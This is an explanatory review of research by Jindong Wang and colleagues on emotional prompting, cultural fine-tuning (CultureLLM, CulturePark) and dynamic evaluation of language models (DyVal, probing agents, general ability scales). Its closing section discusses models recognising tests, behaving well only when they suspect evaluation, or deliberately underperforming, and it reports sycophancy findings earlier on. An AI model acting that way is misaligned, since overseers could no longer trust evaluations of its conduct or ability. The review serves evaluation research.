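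Emotional wording may affect the tone of an answer more than its accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found accuracy changes of about 2% or less in GPT-4o mini, and concluded that positive wording makes the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree or praise. This evidence is weak because they did no significance tests, and the same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. Encouragement made the model's feedback on mathematics more positive only when the model, rather than a person, had written it.

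The newer studies therefore do not support EmotionPrompt as a general way to improve accuracy. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short questions, so they do not show what emotional wording does in long conversations or with the strongest models of late 2026.

### CultureLLM

After imitating phrasing from different countries in PromptRobust, Wang's group asked whether models could also reflect differences in people's beliefs. By default, models' answers often reflect Western values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five GPT models with international survey data, in which all five models' answers reflected values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt specified another culture.

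In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) tried to correct cultural bias in language models at low cost. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about subjects such as religion, politics and migration. They trained models on many versions of the survey questions because, if models respond differently to different wordings, this might teach them the answers more reliably.

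The researchers chose 50 survey questions and paired each with the typical answer from one culture. They used language as a stand-in for culture, averaging the answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic and from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. GPT-4 then reworded each question, and an automatic filter kept five versions close in meaning to the original. Next, a program marked words that could be replaced, GPT-4 suggested synonyms, and the filter checked the results again. Each version produced two new questions, so the 50 originals yielded 500 additional training examples, which kept the original survey answers.

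Finally, the group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the original and new examples, producing one model for each of nine cultures for about $6 per model. They also trained a single model, CultureLLM-One, on the data for all nine cultures.

Fifty people who had studied English rated the new questions 4.60 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. But the filter let through some odd changes. One question was about whether making one's parents proud was a main goal in life, and an "equivalent" version changed this to bringing "vanity to my parents".

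The main evaluation used 59 test sets with 68,607 items in the nine languages, mostly for detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content. On average F1, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and performed about as well as GPT-4. CultureLLM-One beat GPT-3.5 by more than 4%. On 65 open-ended questions, with Gemini Pro as judge, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 in every culture except Turkish.

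Better spam detection is only indirect evidence that a model has learned a culture's values. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused the CultureLLM approach with newer open models. Survey training raised the average F1 of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's average from 30.0 to 28.0. It reduced the share of unusable replies in both versions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required form.

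They also tested each culture's model on every other culture. If training had captured real differences, each model should have done best on its own culture, which would give a score of 1.0. The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.76. Adding stories about everyday social norms to the survey data raised this to 0.89.

### CulturePark

Rewording a survey question adds no new information about a culture. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) tried to get richer data from conversations between simulated people. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, an English speaker who leads each conversation, and a "delegate" from another culture, such as Abdul for Arabic or Javier for Spanish. The two characters discuss a question from the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys.

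The prompt includes the survey answer from the delegate's culture and an instruction for both speakers to conform to their cultures. Without this instruction, Abdul sometimes contradicted the Arabic survey answers. Further prompts request reasons or related customs to avoid repetition in the conversation.

GPT-4 then extracts opinions about the target culture from the dialogue. The researchers remove opinions that are irrelevant or that contradict the survey, group similar ones and keep one from each group. They turn 4,100 survey items into 41,000 training examples this way, and use them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 for eight cultures.

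On 41 content-moderation datasets, these models beat GPT-4 in five cultures and came close in the other three. In Arabic, each stage of the process raised the score, from 0.370 for plain GPT-3.5 to 0.451 with the extracted opinions, 0.486 after checking and 0.514 after removing repetition. In Portuguese, the whole process raised the score only from 0.593 to 0.603. In a test on three cultures, the conversations produced better training data than asking GPT-4 directly for ten reasons behind each survey answer.

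The group also compared models' answers with national scores from a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who described cultures along six dimensions, such as individualism. Answers from CulturePark's models were closer to these scores than GPT-4's. In a teaching experiment, 24 people learned about a culture by talking to either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then took the same survey as an exam. Those who used CulturePark gave answers closer to the national scores, with an average distance of 175.75 compared with 215.59, and were more satisfied. However, each culture had only two learners per model.

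### Culture or stereotype?

The exam also shows the main objection to this approach. It rewards learners for answering as the average member of a country would, but no average represents everyone in a culture. For example, CultureLLM's training data gives "Strongly agree" as the Arabic answer to whether men make better political leaders than women, which leaves out people in Jordan and Iraq who disagree.

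Simulated speakers can make the problem worse. Abdul, one of these speakers, has to defend the majority answer, and the process then turns his defence into a general claim, such as "The Arabian equate their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". The added reasons sound like cultural knowledge but come from GPT-3.5, whose bias the project was meant to correct.

Recent experiments support this concern. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from people in up to 14 countries, then asked each model to answer as people of various nationalities, ages and social classes. Training brought the answers closer to those of real respondents, with gains of 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it also made simulated people from different countries much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differed between countries,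 real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and the fine-tuned models less than 11.

The fine-tuned models often gained accuracy by choosing the most popular answer. When asked how often people attend religious services, for example, they mostly gave the answer that 39% of real respondents chose. One version of Qwen-3 instead favoured an answer that only 6% chose.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on many countries at once, so their results apply more directly to CultureLLM-One than to the separate models. But diversity collapsed even though they deliberately included varied answers from individuals, whereas CultureLLM removes disagreement within a culture before training.

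In the CulturePark paper, Li and colleagues in Wang's group instead blame stereotypes on the shortage of non-English training data, and argue that better cultural representation will reduce them. In CultureLLM, they acknowledge that the boundaries of a culture are unclear and defend the survey as a more objective source than text drawn only from English or Chinese. These arguments address the criticism that models ignore other cultures, but not the criticism that a model may treat everyone in a culture as alike. Addressing that would require training and testing on the full range of people's answers.

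## How Wang thinks language models should be evaluated

Some scores in the robustness studies depended on whether a model answered in the expected format as well as on whether it could do the task. From mid-2023, Wang studied evaluation as a subject in its own right.

### Wang's own statements

Wang argued for better evaluation in *Trustworthiness in the era of large models*, the slides for a 2023 tutorial, writing that without proper evaluation there would be "no guarantee for true intelligence". On one slide, Wang asked whether existing evaluations are enough and linked to articles that cast doubt on them, including "No, GPT4 can't ace MIT".

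Wang also listed open questions, including what would serve as a definitive Turing test for language models, how to measure the gap between people and artificial general intelligence, and how to guarantee that an evaluation is itself correct. The last question is especially hard because there is no agreed measure of general ability to check a new test against.

In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, Wang recalls having expected, as a machine learning researcher, to understand current models, and admits "I was wrong". Wang found it extremely difficult to know why language models generalise to new cases or fail to, and so moved into understanding and evaluating AI. Wang believes that people should better understand and control AI's risks "before applying it to everyone", but does not say how much understanding would be enough.

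### What, where and how to evaluate

The other arguments in this section come from papers that Jindong Wang co-wrote. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang et al., 2023), on which he was one of two corresponding authors, organised the field around three questions.

"What to evaluate" means the task, such as translation, medical advice or ethical judgement. "Where to evaluate" means the dataset or benchmark, and "how to evaluate" means the procedure for running and scoring the test. A problem with any of the three can make a result misleading.

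In their survey, Chang and colleagues argue that evaluation should be a discipline in its own right. Older machine learning methods often retrain a model several times, holding back a different part of the data each time. This is impractical for very large models, so researchers came to rely on fixed test sets. Chang and colleagues warn that these sets may no longer be enough to show what a model can do.

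### How DyVal generates new questions

One reason is data contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks are also available, so a high score may reflect skill, memorized answers or both.

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), with Wang as corresponding author, proposed dynamic evaluation, which generates new test items at a chosen difficulty instead of reusing a published set. Fixed tests stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and adjustable difficulty also addresses this problem.

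DyVal has three parts. A generator builds a random graph of points joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Constraints set the graph's size and the values and operations it may contain. A description function then turns the graph into an English problem.

For arithmetic, the graph is a tree with numbers at the bottom and an operation at each point above them. One of the paper's examples starts with 9, 3 and 4:

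- 9 + 3 = 12
- √4 = 2
- 12 − 2 = 10

The description function gives each point in the tree an arbitrary name and generates a sentence for it, such as "The value of aaa is 9." It then adds a question about the value at the top, which is 10 in this example. The program computes the answer as it builds the tree, so nobody has to solve the problem by hand. A deeper tree requires more steps, and a wider one has more inputs at each step. The program can also shuffle the sentences or add irrelevant ones.

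The paper gives a formula for the chance that two generated trees are identical. With depth d, width w, k possible operations and n possible numbers, it is

P = 1 ÷ (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

A tree of depth 4 and width 2 has seven operations and eight numbers. With six possible operations and ten possible numbers, the chance is 1/(6^7 × 10^8), or about 3.6 × 10^−14. The paper gives about 10^−15, which is roughly 36 times too small.

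The formula also assumes that every operation has two inputs, but squaring and taking a square root need only one. Trees with these operations are smaller, so they are more likely to repeat. If the program picks all six operations equally often, the chance of a match at depth 4 is about 1 in 48,000. At the easiest level there are only 420 possible problems, so a test set of 500 must contain repeats. But trees of depth 4 still allow about two trillion different problems, far too many for a model to memorise.

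### What DyVal found

Zhu and colleagues created seven tasks at four levels of difficulty. They generated 500 problems for each level and repeated the test three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the tasks, averaged over three ways of ordering the sentences.

| Task | GPT-4, easiest | GPT-4, hardest | GPT-3.5, easiest | GPT-3.5, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99 | 79 | 97 | 72 |
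| Linear equations | 57 | 37 | 36 | 17 |
| Boolean logic (true or false?) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Deductive logic (what follows from the premises?) | 94 | 90 | 82 | 57 |
| Reachability (is there a route between two points?) | 87 | 71 | 62 | 54 |
| Maximum path (which route has the highest total?) | 32 | 13 | 28 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did almost equally well on easy arithmetic, but their scores differed more on harder problems. The seventh task was abductive logic, in which a model must infer what a known conclusion implies about its premises. GPT-4 fell from 89% at the first difficulty level to 58% at the third, but GPT-3.5 rose from 42% to 58%. A model should not get better as problems get harder, so GPT-3.5 may have favoured an answer that was more often correct at the higher levels.

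This certainly happened on reachability. When the researchers made half the correct answers "True" and half "False", GPT-3.5 answered "True" every time, so it scored 50%. Its reachability scores in the table are therefore not evidence that it can reason.

Three open models with excellent results on public benchmarks, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B, scored zero on every DyVal task. Zhu and colleagues suggested that contamination or poor training data might explain the contrast. But a model that guessed on Boolean logic would be right about half the time, so these models probably did not give their answers in the required form, between triple angle brackets. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they had memorised the public benchmarks.

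The researchers also gave the hardest mathematics and logic problems to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who each tried five problems per task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the average person on most tasks, though GPT-4 struggled with linear equations and abductive logic. Long lists of values with names like "aaf" are awkward to follow, and the researchers accept that such problems may be harder for people than for models.

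Some of the printed examples of GPT-4's failures raise Wang's question of how to guarantee that an evaluation is correct. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-4 chose every step correctly but made a small multiplication error, answering 20.8167 instead of 20.8333, which was outside the permitted error of 0.01%. In three abductive logic problems, GPT-4's answer matches the paper's listed correct answer. In one of these, both are "N/A", although the problem's rules give "False". These may only be mistakes in the appendix, but they show that automatically generated questions still need checking.

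### Training for a test that changes

New questions stop a model from recalling answers, but developers can still train it on the same kind of question. Zhu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a small number of generated problems from the three easier levels, then testing it on the hardest level. Its score rose from 55% to 85% on abductive logic and from 50% to 97% on reachability.

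The model could not have memorised the answers to the new test, so it had learned something that carried over to harder problems. Wang's group presented this as a benefit. In another experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 on DyVal problems also raised its scores on six existing benchmarks. But such training makes models harder to compare, because if one developer trains on DyVal's public generator and another does not, the difference in their models' scores may mostly reflect practice with the format.

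### Rewriting existing benchmarks

DyVal works only on problems that a program can build and solve, which rules out most questions about law or history. Zhu, Jindong Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* by rewriting questions from existing benchmarks.

In this method, one language model, the "probing agent", rewrites a question, and a second, the "judge agent", checks whether the new version still tests the same thing. If the judge rejects it, the probing agent tries again. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo for both roles because weaker models often changed a question's meaning or missed such changes.

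The five kinds of rewriting are rewording the question, rewording the answer choices, shuffling the choices, adding irrelevant context and adding a plausible wrong choice. Thirty people checked 1,800 rewritten questions. They judged 94% equivalent to the originals and found the listed answer still correct for 97%.

All six models did worse on the rewritten versions of all four benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from 95.2% to 88.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues took these drops as a sign of possible contamination.

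However, the rewritten questions may simply be harder. Adding a wrong choice, which gives anyone another way to make a mistake, was among the changes that lowered scores the most. Shuffling the choices should badly hurt a model that has memorised which letter is correct, but it had little effect on scores and sometimes improved them.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the group had experts write 30 new reasoning questions, which no model could have seen. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the originals and the rewritten versions. This fits the contamination explanation, but the test was too small to be conclusive, because even the drop GPT-4-Turbo had shown on the public reasoning benchmarks, less than seven points, would be only about two questions out of 30.

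In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), working without Wang, made a better comparison. They rewrote 500 questions from the 1983 to 2023 editions of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and all 30 from 2024. If rewriting only made questions harder, scores should fall about equally on old and new ones. Across 16 models, scores fell by an average of 24.9% of their original value on the older questions and 11.8% on the 2024 ones.

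The pattern also held for most of the strongest models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 9.5% on the older questions and 6.5% on the newer ones. The larger losses on older questions support the view that models had seen some of them before. But with only 30 questions from 2024, a single answer changes a score by more than three points, and Huang and colleagues ran each test only once.

### Measuring what a question demands

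Even an uncontaminated test gives an average score that depends on how hard its questions are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to measure question difficulty and model ability on the same scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026). Wang was one of 26 authors and did not lead the work. The last author was José Hernández-Orallo, probably the "Jose" whom Wang mentions in the Future of Life Institute statement as a long-standing collaborator.

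The researchers defined 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover a task's length and its "atypicality", meaning how unlikely the question or something similar is to have appeared elsewhere. Low atypicality is a sign of possible contamination, so the researchers rate that risk instead of trying to remove it.

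GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly, as long as those questions demand no more than that level on any other scale.

These profiles can explain results that seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. On the three relevant scales, the model's ability was between 4.2 and 4.5, while typical questions are at levels 0 to 2 in GSM8K and around 4 or 5 in OlymMATH Hard.

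The ratings also showed that none of the 20 benchmarks both tested only the ability its designers claimed and covered a good range of difficulty. For example, the questions in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge they required than in how much reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues next trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. On new tasks, a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text scored 0.79.

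Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar kinds of question, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

The fall to 0.75 matters most for practical use, because people often want to know how a model will do on something new. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), the fall came mainly from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The question set also has very few good items at level 5 or above. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the scales need harder questions to measure the models of late 2026.

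### When a model recognises the test

A model can still recognise a test that uses new questions and better scales. Some models have written during a test that they suspected it was one. Such remarks make good behaviour harder to interpret in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, although they do not show that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

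This is less of a problem for DyVal. A model can easily recognise the artificial wording as a test, but it still has to solve the problem, so recognition would distort the score only if the model deliberately did badly. In a test of conduct, a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. New scenarios would not prevent this unless they were also realistic enough to pass for ordinary use.

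Wang cited DyVal to the Future of Life Institute as an example of research relevant to existential safety, because understanding what AI can do helps people assess its risks. That is reasonable for risks that depend on a model's abilities, but DyVal does not test how a model would use those abilities. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add scales for models' values and behavioural tendencies, but they themselves predict only whether a model will answer correctly.
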